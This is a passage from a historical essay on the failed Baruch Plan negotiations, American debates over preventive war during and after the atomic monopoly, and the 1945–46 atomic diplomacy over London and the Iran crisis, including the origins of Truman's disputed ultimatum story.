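Baruch pressed for a decision, and at the end of December ten members of the commission approved a report based largely on his proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority would accept a ban on atomic weapons only as part of a treaty that also set up a full system of control, so it rejected Gromyko's proposal to ban the weapons first. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Baruch resigned, and in March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the commission.

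The talks lasted almost three more years. In 1947 the commission rejected twelve Soviet amendments and approved a second report, with ten members in favour, Poland abstaining and the Soviet Union now voting against. By the middle of that year even Oppenheimer was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. Wu writes that the United States stayed partly because its allies advised against leaving. In May 1948 the commission admitted that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed its reports that summer, and in the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6, with 4 abstentions. The Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949, after the American monopoly had ended.

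### Who would have given up what, and when

Both governments said they would accept a world without national atomic weapons, but they disagreed about who should take the first risk. Baruch left the exact stages to be set in the treaty, so this table gives only an approximate order for the middle steps of his plan.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch: treaty takes effect | Gives up its veto over punishment and begins disclosures | Gives up its veto over punishment |
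| Baruch: Authority surveys raw materials | Opens its deposits to the survey | Reveals its deposits and admits foreign inspectors |
| Baruch: Authority takes over dangerous plants | Hands over its plants in stages | Hands over any plants it has, and with them its chance of building a bomb |
| Baruch: control works fully | Stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and shares the remaining know-how | Nothing more |
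| Gromyko: treaty takes effect | Stops making bombs and promises not to use them | Promises not to make or use bombs |
| Gromyko: within three months | Destroys all its bombs | Has none to destroy |
| Gromyko: later | Shares scientific and perhaps industrial knowledge | Accepts whatever controls the powers agree on, and keeps its veto |

In his speech, Baruch offered to yield control of American plants by stages, but bomb production would stop and disposal of existing bombs would begin only once an adequate control system was in effective operation. This offer was less generous than Atomic Archive's account of the plan, which has the United States cutting its arsenal after each stage of control.

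Molotov called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, and the order of its stages shows why he could think so. The United States would have gone on making bombs while foreign officials mapped Soviet uranium. It could also have stopped at any stage by finding the controls inadequate, and would have lost little by doing so. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". If Washington had withdrawn after the survey, it would have kept its bombs and learned much about the Soviet atomic industry, which American planners still could not target in 1949.

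Zaidi and Dafoe count the early survey among Baruch's changes, but the three leaders had already put raw materials second in their declaration of November 1945, so the advantage the survey gave the United States predated Baruch's involvement. That advantage may also have been unintended, since an authority meant to own all the uranium would first need to locate it.

Even if the plan had fully succeeded, it would not have removed the American lead. The United States would still have had the engineers who built the first bombs, while the Soviet Union would have given up its own effort before learning whether it worked. The consultants' plan to spread the Authority's plants around the world would have narrowed this gap, but only in the last stage, and a Soviet leader would have had to survive the earlier stages to benefit.

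American officials had an equally good objection to Gromyko's plan, which would have required them to destroy their bombs before anyone had agreed how to check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Many Americans were also counting on the bomb to make up for the divisions the country had sent home. Wu quotes the historian Joseph Lieberman, who argues that the bomb seemed more worth protecting as the rest of American military power shrank.

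The immediate military loss would have been small, however, since the arsenal of 1946 could not have won a war. Gromyko's draft dealt with the weapons and did not restrict reactors or scientists, so the United States could have started again sooner than anyone else. The larger sacrifice would have been the bombs it had not yet made. The danger, which no American government could have ruled out, was that the United States would keep the agreement in public view while the Soviet Union, a closed police state, broke it undetected.

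### How sincere was the offer?

The people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the first version of the plan, believed in international control, and Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that they thought their scheme would work. Bernard Baruch, who presented the final version, was willing to do without an agreement. Stimson, Acheson and Patterson argued for one in private memoranda to the president, which were not written to impress the public. Congress also left room for an agreement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided that a treaty on international control would override the Act, although it banned any sharing of industrial information until Congress was satisfied with the safeguards.

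The case that the United States was sincere but self-serving rests mainly on Baruch. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians largely conclude that he and his colleagues did not try harder because they thought they had already offered as much as was safe. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected failure to leave the United States ahead for decades. That expectation depended on how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, which Groves usually put at twenty years. A negotiator who believed him had little reason to make concessions in 1946, but would have had much more reason to hurry if he had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949.

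Some historians, including Shane Maddock in *Nuclear Apartheid*, think the plan was designed as a propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe do not adopt this view of Baruch's motives, but they think the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating only for propaganda. That would be at about the time of Baruch's speech, and it would help to explain why the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, while the commission was in session. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise describe the Soviet proposals as an attempt to embarrass the United States and learn about its programme.

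One Soviet cable is hard to reconcile with the view that the American offer was only propaganda. It reports that in November 1946 the American ambassador in Moscow told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Truman was interested in atomic control, and asked for a meeting with Stalin. A government that only wanted to look good had no need to say this in private. The remark does not prove that Truman was ready to offer better terms, but it suggests that he was still interested after the summer.

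Zaidi and Dafoe find that support for international control was wide but tenuous, and that some of it was cynical. Officials could gain from backing the idea even if it failed, by pleasing a frightened public and leaving Moscow with the blame. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department. Stimson was about to retire, so he could leave a legacy at little risk to himself. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that he wanted either an enforceable ban on atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its allies, so he could support international control and later withdraw that support without changing his mind.

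An official who wants a legacy may also want the policy to succeed, so suspicion of motives can go too far. Stimson's memorandum took a position he knew would be unpopular with several colleagues. Zaidi and Dafoe also rely heavily on Herken's history, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. The description "sincere on self-serving terms" broadly fits American policy up to June 1946. After that, the Americans defended their plan rather than negotiating over it, and it becomes hard to tell whether their offer was firm or just for show.

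### Could Stalin and the Senate have accepted the same terms?

A treaty needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Baruch had already promised the senators that safeguards would come before disclosures, and public alarm about Soviet spies in February 1946 made them less likely to accept fewer safeguards. In practice, that order meant foreign inspectors would be inside the Soviet Union before the United States gave up anything important.

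Stalin probably would not have accepted any treaty that left him without a bomb. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko was speaking forty years afterwards and had a diplomatic defeat to explain, but his account is consistent with the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb, which continued throughout the talks.

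Both sides would have objected to Stimson's terms. Senators would have asked how anyone could know that the Soviet Union had stopped work, and Stalin would have had to stop before he had a single bomb while the Americans kept theirs in storage. Baruch could have dropped his demand on the veto and lost almost nothing, as the Canadian delegate's advice implied. That would have removed the most prominent Soviet objection, but the plan would still have required inspectors. The two sides might also have brought in the ban and the controls at the same time, a compromise that Molotov's proposal of November 1946 seemed to approach, but Stalin would still have had to open his programme to foreigners. As late as November 1948, when the commission was discussing quotas on atomic production, a Soviet directive to the delegation stated that quotas were useless without a ban on the weapons.

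Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the talks overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. If so, the failure is poor evidence about American restraint, because a much more generous offer would probably have failed too.

The steps the United States was willing to take without Soviet consent are a more telling test of its restraint. In November 1945 Bush and Groves suggested one such step to Byrnes in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. Once the talks had reached a favourable point, the United States might announce that it would keep making explosive material but store it as metal bars instead of building it into bombs. It could later invite international inspectors to check. Bush and Groves wanted to show that the United States did not intend to launch a surprise attack, and they thought the only drawback would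 be a delay before it could use the material in a war.

This promise would have placed a real limit on American power without requiring Soviet agreement. The joint declaration later that month contained no similar promise, and the United States kept adding to its stock of bombs throughout the negotiations. Because it still stored those bombs as parts, it would have given up very little by making the promise.

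## The argument for preventive war and its rejection

Force was an alternative to negotiation for keeping the Soviet Union from secretly building a bomb. Between 1945 and 1950 a few officers, officials and intellectuals urged the United States to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, while the Americans still had the advantage. Later accounts often group them together, although some wanted a war and others hoped the threat of one would be enough.

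### Who proposed what

Most of the American statements below appear in RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, or in Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000). The statements by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell come from Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994).

| Who | When and to whom | Words | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces | Early 1946, *New York Times* | "hit it before it starts" | Strike first at an attacker |
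| Bertrand Russell | 3 December 1947, Royal Empire Society | "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you" | Ultimatum |
| Bertrand Russell | May 1948, private letter | "I do not think the Russians will yield without war" | Ultimatum, expecting a refusal |
| Air War College students | June 1948, internal paper | "the only ultimate means of attaining security" | War before the Soviet Union had the bomb |
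| Francis Matthews, Secretary of the Navy | 25 August 1950, crowd at the Boston Navy Yard | "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace" | War, or the threat of it |
| General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College | About 1 September 1950, *Montgomery Advertiser* | "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" | War, if ordered |

Groves is on most lists of advocates of preventive war, but the evidence about him is uneven. According to RAND, he told the *New York Times* in September 1945 that the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan. This cannot be entirely right, because Baruch did not present his plan until June 1946, and the headline of the article RAND cites is about keeping the bomb secret. A paper Groves wrote in January 1946 is better evidence. He called for either an enforceable ban on atomic weapons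 or American supremacy, and argued that a truly realistic country would destroy the atomic plants of any power it did not fully trust before they became dangerous. But he was complaining that Americans were too idealistic to do this, and he stopped just short of recommending it.

Arnold and his deputy, Ira Eaker, talked about pre-emption, meaning striking an enemy who was preparing to attack. They also had a financial interest in the idea, since a strategy of striking first would bring more money to the bomber force. Other officers blurred the line between pre-emption and preventive war by redefining aggression. Anderson, the main writer of an official report on the air war against Japan, wrote in 1947 that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force meant for America's eventual destruction. By that definition, the United States could claim self-defence if it attacked a Soviet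 bomb factory.

In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the Bikini tests made a similar recommendation. It called offensive measures "the only generally effective means of defense" and wanted the country to redefine aggression. The Joint Chiefs bracketed these paragraphs and sent the report to Truman. Forrestal attached a letter explaining that the paragraphs called for a law requiring the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile takes this as support for preventive war. The board may have meant only pre-emption, but "retaliation" for an attack that has not happened could also cover preventive war.

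The clearest calls for war during the monopoly were internal. In April 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had sat on the Bikini board, argued for preventive atomic war in a classified memorandum to the Navy's General Board. The Air War College paper followed two months later, but it was a student exercise at a school Anderson ran.

Russell wanted a world government with a monopoly of major weapons, and he thought the United States could frighten the Soviet Union into joining. Perkins distinguishes between calling for war, making a threat that will probably work, and making a threat that will probably lead to war. He finds that Russell never called for war unconditionally and that from 1945 to 1947 he publicly said the Soviet Union would probably give way. Russell became more pessimistic in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia. His letter to Walter Marseille that May is the only place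 Perkins finds him recommending the threat while expecting it to fail.

The distinction matters less than Russell's defenders suggest. In October 1945 he wrote that if the Soviet Union refused after time to reflect, war would be justified and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find". *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* defends him on the ground that his threat was meant to prevent war. It also describes Albert Einstein's alternative, which was to invite the Russians into a world government and go ahead without them if they declined. Einstein had the same aim as Russell, but his proposal did not require an ultimatum.

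Russell's later statements show why recollections should be read with care. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a Communist invention. Marseille published Russell's letter to him the following year, and in 1959 Russell told the BBC that the story was entirely true and that he did not repent of it. In his autobiography he wrote that in 1948 he had thought Moscow very likely to yield, but he had told Marseille the opposite.

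The evidence for two other famous figures is mostly of this weaker kind. The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly asked in 1950 why the United States should bomb the Soviets tomorrow rather than today, but the remark was first published in a magazine obituary in 1957. RAND lists Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, among the most hawkish advocates. The source for his private views is the diary of his doctor, Lord Moran, published in 1966. It records Churchill saying in 1946 that the West should not wait until Russia was ready. He was more guarded in Parliament in January 1948, when he asked the Western powers to bring matters to a head and seek a settlement before it was too late.

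Matthews and Anderson spoke a year after the monopoly had ended, during the Korean War. Truman rebuked Matthews, and the Air Force removed Anderson from his post.

### The case for war

Advocates of preventive war argued that the United States should fight the Soviet Union sooner rather than later. In their view, the Soviet government was hostile, was going to build a bomb, and would not admit the inspectors who might have stopped it. If a war was coming, it would do far less damage while only the United States had atomic weapons. The United States would never again have such an advantage, so every year of delay would make the eventual war worse.

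This argument can hold even if a later war is not certain. Suppose an early war would kill 10 million people and a later one 200 million. If the early war prevented the later one, it would result in fewer deaths on average as long as the chance of the later war was above 5 per cent. The advocates were right that war was becoming more destructive. The Harmon committee estimated in 1949 that the planned bombing would kill up to 2.7 million people. By February 1955, a Pentagon study of a much larger offensive estimated 60 million deaths.

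Some advocates added that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West by every means short of open attack, and held back from that only because it was not yet convenient. Others thought that only an actual war would make democracies mobilise enough strength to stop Soviet expansion. The officials who rejected preventive war in 1950 still called this second claim "a powerful argument in the light of history".

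An ultimatum was also attractive because it might achieve the same result without any fighting, if Soviet leaders believed the threat and accepted inspection.

All of these arguments underrate the chance that two hostile powers with atomic bombs would avoid a war. In November 1948 Russell told an audience at Westminster School in London that if Soviet aggression continued, the choices were war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. Perkins points out that Russell left out peaceful coexistence, which is what happened. Nobody could have been confident of that in 1948, and the outcome does not prove that it was likely. But the argument also depends on the early war being decisive, a question American officials had studied.

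### Why officials said no

The fullest official answer is in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that Truman ordered after the Soviet test. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote it between February and April 1950. The team considered carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, and going to war, but recommended building up the West's strength much faster.

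Their first objection to war was military. In line with the Harmon committee's findings, they objected that bombing alone would neither force a surrender nor stop the Red Army from overrunning most or all of Europe and Asia. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) argued to the general public that Western Europe would be worth more to Moscow than everything American bombers could destroy in Russia.

Other officials left open the possibility that bombing could end a war. CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, also from 1950, said that all control of the Soviet state ran through Moscow, and that destroying the city and many of the leaders might bring about complete disintegration and revolution. An advocate of war could have quoted this, but it deserves less weight than the Harmon committee's findings because it was a passing remark in a paper about Soviet intentions,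 whereas the committee had spent months on the effects of bombing.

Even a victory would have left the United States responsible for a ruined continent. Nitze's team discussed this most directly when considering the option of withdrawal. They imagined Americans turning in desperation to a surprise attack after the Soviet Union had occupied Europe and Asia for years. They called restoring order afterwards "appalling" and thought it unlikely to succeed. Stimson, by then retired, had publicly made the related objection that Americans "as conquerors would be terribly miscast". John Foster Dulles, a future Secretary of State, thought starting a war would put free institutions at home in the utmost peril.

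Nitze's team expected Americans to rally behind a war once it had begun, but also expected many to doubt that it was just or that their government had honestly tried everything else. The team expected stronger doubts in Western Europe, especially after a Soviet occupation in which anyone able to speak up for the American side would probably have been killed. Allied opinion had a practical effect at least once, in July 1950, when American officials asked their British counterparts whether the two countries should attack the Soviet Union if China entered the Korean War. According to RAND, the British did not support the idea and the Americans quickly dropped it.

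Finally, some people thought starting such a war was wrong. Henry Wallace called talk of it "not only immoral, but stupid". Nitze's team wrote that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and judged that these less tangible objections were enough to rule one out. They made an exception if a Soviet attack was under way or imminent, in which case the United States should try to strike first. American policy in 1950 was therefore close to what Arnold had recommended in 1946, but rejected what Anderson wanted.

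NSC 68 addressed the idea of an atomic ultimatum in a single sentence, stating without explanation that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force an agreement on Moscow. The sentence is good evidence of the government's attitude in 1950, but it does not show whether officials had refrained from quieter threats in the preceding years.

### How much the moral objection mattered

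*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a 2008 study for the Pentagon, concludes that a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly, but the documents support a weaker claim.

Officials nearly always paired the moral objection to preventive war with a military one that would have been enough by itself. Nitze's team wrote mainly about how Americans and Europeans would feel about a surprise attack. Even a leader with no scruples could take those feelings seriously, because he would need voters and allies. Nitze's team was also arguing for an expensive build-up, which gave it a reason to make the alternatives look as bad as possible.

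The advocates' own behaviour is better evidence that morality mattered. Gentile observes that they were often cryptic, because preventive war went against the American ideal of never throwing the first punch. Anderson called a first strike defence, and Forrestal called it retaliation. They would not have needed these words if their colleagues and the public had not cared who started a war. The norm therefore made preventive war harder to propose, and may have kept some officials from considering it.

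The norm against preventive war had limited force, however. Since 1947, Anderson had been lecturing officers on the merits of attacking first, and the Air Force removed him only after he made the same argument to a newspaper. The norm also did not stop officials from planning to kill millions of Soviet civilians if the Soviet Union started a war.

Truman's private language about the bomb suggests he felt the moral objection personally. In his memoirs he wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." But Gentile warns that Truman was writing after 1950 and projected later ideas about deterrence back onto the late 1940s, when military planners were thinking about how to win a war. During the monopoly, the moral objection was never the only obstacle to a promising attack, so nobody can say whether it would have been enough on its own to restrain Truman.

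### How long the Americans thought they had

Advocates of preventive war needed to know when the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons, and American officials disagreed about the date. In 1945 Bush and Conant predicted that it would take three or four years, until 1948 or 1949, while Groves predicted twenty years, until 1965. In January 1947 General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans, told the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953.

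The overestimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb weaken the argument that the United States showed restraint. A president who fully intended in July 1948 to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb would have commanded a stockpile of about 50 bombs that was growing every month, and his intelligence service would have told him he had at least two years and probably five. His best plan would have been to wait until his arsenal was larger and attack shortly before he expected the first Soviet test. He would still have been waiting when that test came in August 1949, and his record until then would have looked the same as Truman's.

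The months after the Soviet test are therefore more informative than the four years before it. Truman now knew that the lead was shrinking. The Soviet Union could have had at most a few bombs, while the United States had 170. If Truman had only been waiting for the best moment to attack, he might have hurried to do so before it passed. Instead, he increased production of atomic bombs and approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. RAND finds no sign that calls for preventive war increased immediately after the test.

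This counts against the idea that Truman was biding his time, but it does not show that he passed up a war he could have won.

### The debate after the monopoly

Interest in preventive war grew once the Soviet Union had the bomb. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that American officials took the idea seriously between 1949 and 1954. RAND, relying heavily on his research, gives many examples. In November 1950 the CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, asked how far the United States would let itself be driven before it attacked the problem at its heart, in Moscow. Two months later Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, sent Truman a plan for an air and naval war against China, and for atomic bombardment of the Soviet Union if it joined in. Truman replied that the plan was "Top Secret malarky".

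Truman's diary shows that during the Korean War he considered ending the fighting by sending Stalin an atomic ultimatum. He never sent it, and writing about an ultimatum in a diary is very different from ordering one, but the entry makes it harder to argue that he regarded atomic coercion as unthinkable.

Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in 1953, considered preventive war more openly. That September he wrote to Dulles, now Secretary of State, that an endless arms race might oblige them to consider whether their duty to future generations was "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before it had many hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower did not commit himself at the time, but in January 1955 he approved a policy that rejected both preventive war and any attempt to provoke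 war.

The timing makes sense if officials were responding to how usable the US nuclear lead was and how soon it would end. By the summer of 1953 the United States had about 1,000 bombs, which made its lead far more usable than in 1947, but the lead was visibly running out. In 1950 the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to have 200 bombs between mid-1954 and the end of 1955, and reported that an attack on that scale might knock the United States out of a war.

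This suggests that the relative quiet of the monopoly years owed much to weakness and to a belief that there was plenty of time. American moral traditions had changed little by 1953, yet the president himself was now raising the question. The later debate also gives some support to the "would not" reading, because Eisenhower had about twenty times as many bombs as Truman had in mid-1948 and still declined to attack. But by then an attack could bring atomic retaliation. The Pentagon study of February 1955, completed just after Eisenhower's decision, gave no assurance that even a massive first strike would destroy the Soviet atomic force.

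### What the lack of a decision proves

Historians disagree about how close preventive war came to being a real option under Truman. In *War for Peace* (1990), Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel argue that the question deserves a larger place in the history of the early Cold War. RAND finds no evidence for claims that Forrestal, Symington and the Air Force's Vandenberg pressed Truman for a preventive war during the Berlin blockade, and it disputes them. The lack of evidence matters here because these men left papers on other atomic questions from the same months, including Forrestal's diary, and there would probably be some record of such a major proposal.

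The lack of a presidential decision is harder to interpret. RAND describes no meeting during the monopoly at which Truman weighed a preventive attack and turned it down, so his reasons are unclear. He may have found the idea unthinkable, known that he had too few bombs, or assumed that he could return to it later.

The records show that the joint planners were not secretly preparing to start a war. Broiler and Trojan both envisaged a war that began with a Soviet invasion, although Perkins repeats a claim that they were plans for surprise attacks.

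During the monopoly, the military came closest to sending Truman a formal proposal for preventive war in the bracketed paragraphs of the Bikini report. It asked for a new legal definition of aggression that would allow him to strike first, but no such law was enacted.

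## Atomic hints in London and Iran, 1945 to 1946

Secretary of State Byrnes never proposed an atomic war, but he hinted at one within weeks of Hiroshima. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran in 1946, but he probably had not.

### Byrnes and Molotov in London

In September 1945 the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London to begin work on the peace treaties. The United States refused to recognise the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria, and Byrnes wanted Molotov to agree to change them. Before the meeting, Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes was looking to the bomb to get him through it.

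At a reception, Byrnes told Molotov to stop stalling or "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". In fuller accounts, Byrnes was answering Molotov's question about whether he had one in his pocket. Molotov made dismissive jokes of his own. According to American Foreign Relations, he was telling the Americans that Byrnes could not use the bomb to win political concessions.

The remark had the form of compellence, but bombing Moscow over a slow conference was not a credible threat. The ministers went home in October without an agreement. Before they met again in Moscow that December, Byrnes publicly denied that the United States was using the bomb as a diplomatic threat against anyone. At the Moscow meeting, he settled for minor additions to the Romanian and Bulgarian governments.

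Molotov did give one assurance in London. He agreed with the British Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, that Allied troops must leave Iran by 2 March 1946, according to Bevin's statement to Parliament that month (Hansard, 1946). But a treaty already required this, and the Soviet Union missed the date.

Byrnes's hopes for the bomb are part of the evidence for Alperovitz's thesis in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that Truman put off a confrontation over eastern Europe, and delayed the Potsdam conference of July 1945, until the bomb was ready. Alperovitz also argued that Japan was already close to surrender, and that the bombing was meant to weaken the Soviet claim to a share in occupying Japan and to discourage Soviet expansion in Europe and Asia. The historian Barton Bernstein and others replied that American officials had long assumed they would use the bomb once they had it, and that they saw its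 effect on Moscow as a bonus. The London conference is evidence of what Byrnes hoped to gain from the bomb in September, but it cannot settle why Truman had used it in August.

### The crisis in northern Iran

Britain and the Soviet Union had occupied Iran in 1941 because they feared it might side with Germany and because they needed a supply route. According to Nuremberg Media's *Soviet Tanks Cross Border with Iran* (2021), about a third of the wartime aid sent to the Soviet Union went through Iran.

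By the summer of 1945 Stalin wanted more from Iran than a supply route. On 21 June he ordered a "hydrogeological detachment" attached to the Soviet army in northern Iran to search for oil there. On 6 July the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, ordered officials to organise a separatist movement in Iranian Azerbaijan. The movement would have its own party, a fund of a million roubles in foreign currency, and armed groups carrying foreign-made weapons. The historian Jamil Hasanli found these orders in archives in Baku, and they appear in the Cold War International History Project's *New Evidence on the Iran Crisis 1945-46*.

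Both orders came before the first atomic test, and the Soviet Union kept to the plan after Hiroshima. In November armed rebels in Azerbaijan rose against the Iranian government, and the Soviet army hindered the movement of Iranian forces in the north. State Department records show that the United States proposed on 23 November that all foreign troops leave by 1 January. Moscow refused, but the American troops still left on 30 December.

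When the deadline of 2 March 1946 arrived, the Soviet government announced that some of its troops would stay until the situation became clearer. According to the British Cabinet's *Cabinet conclusions on the Soviet failure to withdraw from Iran* (1946), Moscow had not told London first, and Britain sent a protest. The United States followed with a note on 6 March, saying that it could not "remain indifferent", according to the text printed in *U.S. Note to Russia*, a newspaper report of the time.

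Meanwhile, more Soviet troops were arriving. On 7 March Rossow, the American vice consul in Tabriz, the capital of Iranian Azerbaijan, reported "a full scale combat deployment". He counted 20 medium tanks, 20 armoured cars and 40 truckloads of infantry leaving towards Tehran in one night (Rossow, 1946, *The Vice Consul at Tabriz (Rossow) to the Secretary of State*). A Foreign Office official in London thought such reports exaggerated, but the British embassy in Tehran supported Rossow, according to a telegram from Byrnes (1946) and the notes printed with it. A Soviet report to Stalin and Molotov, held by the Wilson Center, confirms that a train carrying tanks was in Tabriz station on 10 March. It also includes a complaint that the British consul kept visiting the places where the trains unloaded.

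On 8 March, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Gallman)*, Byrnes (1946) instructed his embassy to tell Bevin "in strictest confidence" that the United States would take the matter to the Security Council if Moscow gave no satisfactory answer. He did not mention using force. This is the best evidence of American intentions, because he was writing secretly to an ally and had little reason to sound milder than he was.

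A Soviet diplomat in Tehran warned the Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, that Moscow would regard an appeal to the Council as an unfriendly act, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Iran (Murray)* (1946). Iran appealed anyway. On 24 March, the day before the Council opened its session in New York, Moscow announced that its troops would leave within six weeks. Soviet diplomats still tried to postpone the debate, and Gromyko left the chamber when they failed.

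Qavam had been bargaining with the Soviet government at the same time. Early on 5 April he exchanged letters with the Soviet ambassador about an oil company, the withdrawal and Azerbaijan. *The Field of Endless Intrigue* (Conlin, 2025) describes a joint company, 51 per cent Soviet, that would exploit northern Iran's oil for 25 years if the majlis, the Iranian parliament, approved. The rebels got much less; *Memo from a Telegraph Report of Ashurov from Tehran* (Ashurov, 1946) lists permission to teach in Azerbaijani for the first five years of school, one year more than Qavam had offered before. The Soviet troops had left by early May.

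The majlis had seven months to approve the oil company, but by autumn there was still no new majlis to vote on it. On 1 October 1946 Dekanozov passed on instructions reminding the ambassador in Tehran of the treaty's "big political and economic importance" (*Dekanozov telegram to Stalin*). In December Qavam sent the Iranian army into Azerbaijan. The rebel government collapsed within days, and Soviet troops did not return to save it. In September 1947 the American ambassador publicly promised that Americans would support Iran's freedom to choose, and in October the majlis rejected the oil company by 102 votes to 2.

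### The ultimatum that Truman remembered

Truman first spoke of an ultimatum six years after the crisis, at a press conference on 24 April 1952. He was defending his seizure of the steel industry and arguing that the country needed to rearm. To show what military strength could do, he told reporters that he had once ordered Stalin out of Iran. In the transcript (Truman Library, 1952), he dated this to 1945, before the Potsdam conference. When his press secretary corrected him, he said that his facts were right "except as to the time". Later that day a White House spokesman explained that Truman had never sent a formal ultimatum and had meant the note of 6 March 1946.

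*Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis* (Thorpe, 1978) traces how the story changed over the next eight years. The last version in the table appears in TIME's *Good Old Days* and comes from Senator Henry Jackson, who said he had heard it from Truman.

| When | Who told it | The threat | How it reached Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Truman, to reporters | Leave by a certain day, or "we would put some more people in there" | Regular diplomatic channels |
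| 1954 | The historian Nasrollah Fatemi, who had interviewed Truman | Start leaving within a week and finish within six, or American forces would return | A message of 21 March |
| 1956 | Truman, in his memoirs | "A blunt message" | Through Byrnes |
| 1957 | Truman, in the *New York Times* | American land, sea and air forces were preparing to move | Not stated |
| 1959 to 1960 | Truman, to students and then reporters | American forces would go to Iran | Averell Harriman, the ambassador, in person |
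| About 1980 | Jackson | Leave within 48 hours, or the United States would drop the bomb | Gromyko, at the White House |

None of Truman's own versions mentions the atomic bomb, so even if one were true, it would be a case of conventional compellence. Only Jackson's version mentions the bomb, and it is the easiest to disprove. He quoted Truman as saying that the Soviet troops "moved in 24 hours", but Moscow had announced a withdrawal over six weeks.

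Harriman and George Kennan should both have known about an ultimatum, but neither could recall one. Harriman had been travelling home through the Far East that March, and Kennan was running the Moscow embassy in his absence. In 1969 the State Department's historians reported finding no trace of an ultimatum in State or Defense Department files. Several of the State Department's highest officials from 1946 could not confirm one either. When Thorpe wrote to Truman about the contrary evidence in 1971, Truman declined to comment.

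Thorpe suggests that Truman may have confused putting American troops on alert with telling Stalin about it. According to Thorpe, the White House spokesman said in 1952 that three divisions in Austria had been on alert over Iran. That statement may also reflect confusion, since Truman had told reporters the same day about sending three divisions to northern Italy to keep Yugoslavia out of the port of Trieste.

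The lack of documents does not rule out a spoken threat, but someone would have had to deliver it, and the armed forces would have had to prepare to carry it out. Byrnes's secret telegram also shows that he was planning a complaint to the United Nations only two weeks before the supposed ultimatum.

The story spread because historians trusted Truman and copied one another. Fatemi gave the date as 21 March without a footnote, and a later book on Iran repeated it. By 1973 an American history textbook had included a softer version, in which a protest from Truman led the Soviet troops to withdraw. Conlin still presents an American ultimatum as "the stick" that helped to end the crisis. The "implied ultimatum" in Bloomfield and Moulton's chronology may have the same origin.

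### Why the Soviet troops left

Stalin explained the withdrawal himself on 8 May 1946, in a letter to Ja'far Pishevari, the leader of the rebel government. Pishevari had complained that Moscow had raised him to the skies and then thrown him into a precipice. Stalin (1946), in *Joseph V. Stalin to Ja'far Pishevari*, answered that keeping troops in Iran was undermining Soviet policy elsewhere, because the British and Americans could ask why their own troops should leave Egypt, Greece or China if Soviet troops could stay in Iran. The letter became widely known after the Russian historian Natalia Yegorova published it in 1996 with her study of the crisis, which drew on Russian archives.

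Stalin did not mention the bomb or an ultimatum, but this is limited evidence that neither influenced him. He did not mention oil either, although his government had signed the oil agreement a month earlier. He was unlikely to tell a disappointed revolutionary that he had traded the revolution for an oil company, or that he was afraid of the Americans.

The evidence that Stalin wanted oil is stronger than the letter suggests. He had ordered the search for it before the rebellion began, and his diplomats were still pressing for the concession in October. The agreement's deadlines also link oil to the withdrawal. The troops had six weeks to leave and the majlis had seven months to approve the oil company, both counted from 24 March, the day Moscow announced the withdrawal. The two sides had probably settled the outline of the bargain by then, although they did not exchange letters until April.

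Publicity at the United Nations probably mattered as well. Moscow had tried to frighten Qavam out of appealing, and it announced the withdrawal just before the Council could discuss Iran. Stalin's argument about Egypt and Greece was also about how the occupation looked. British and American protest notes in early March had not stopped the tanks, but a debate in front of the world's press was more embarrassing. The oil agreement also gave Stalin something to show for leaving.

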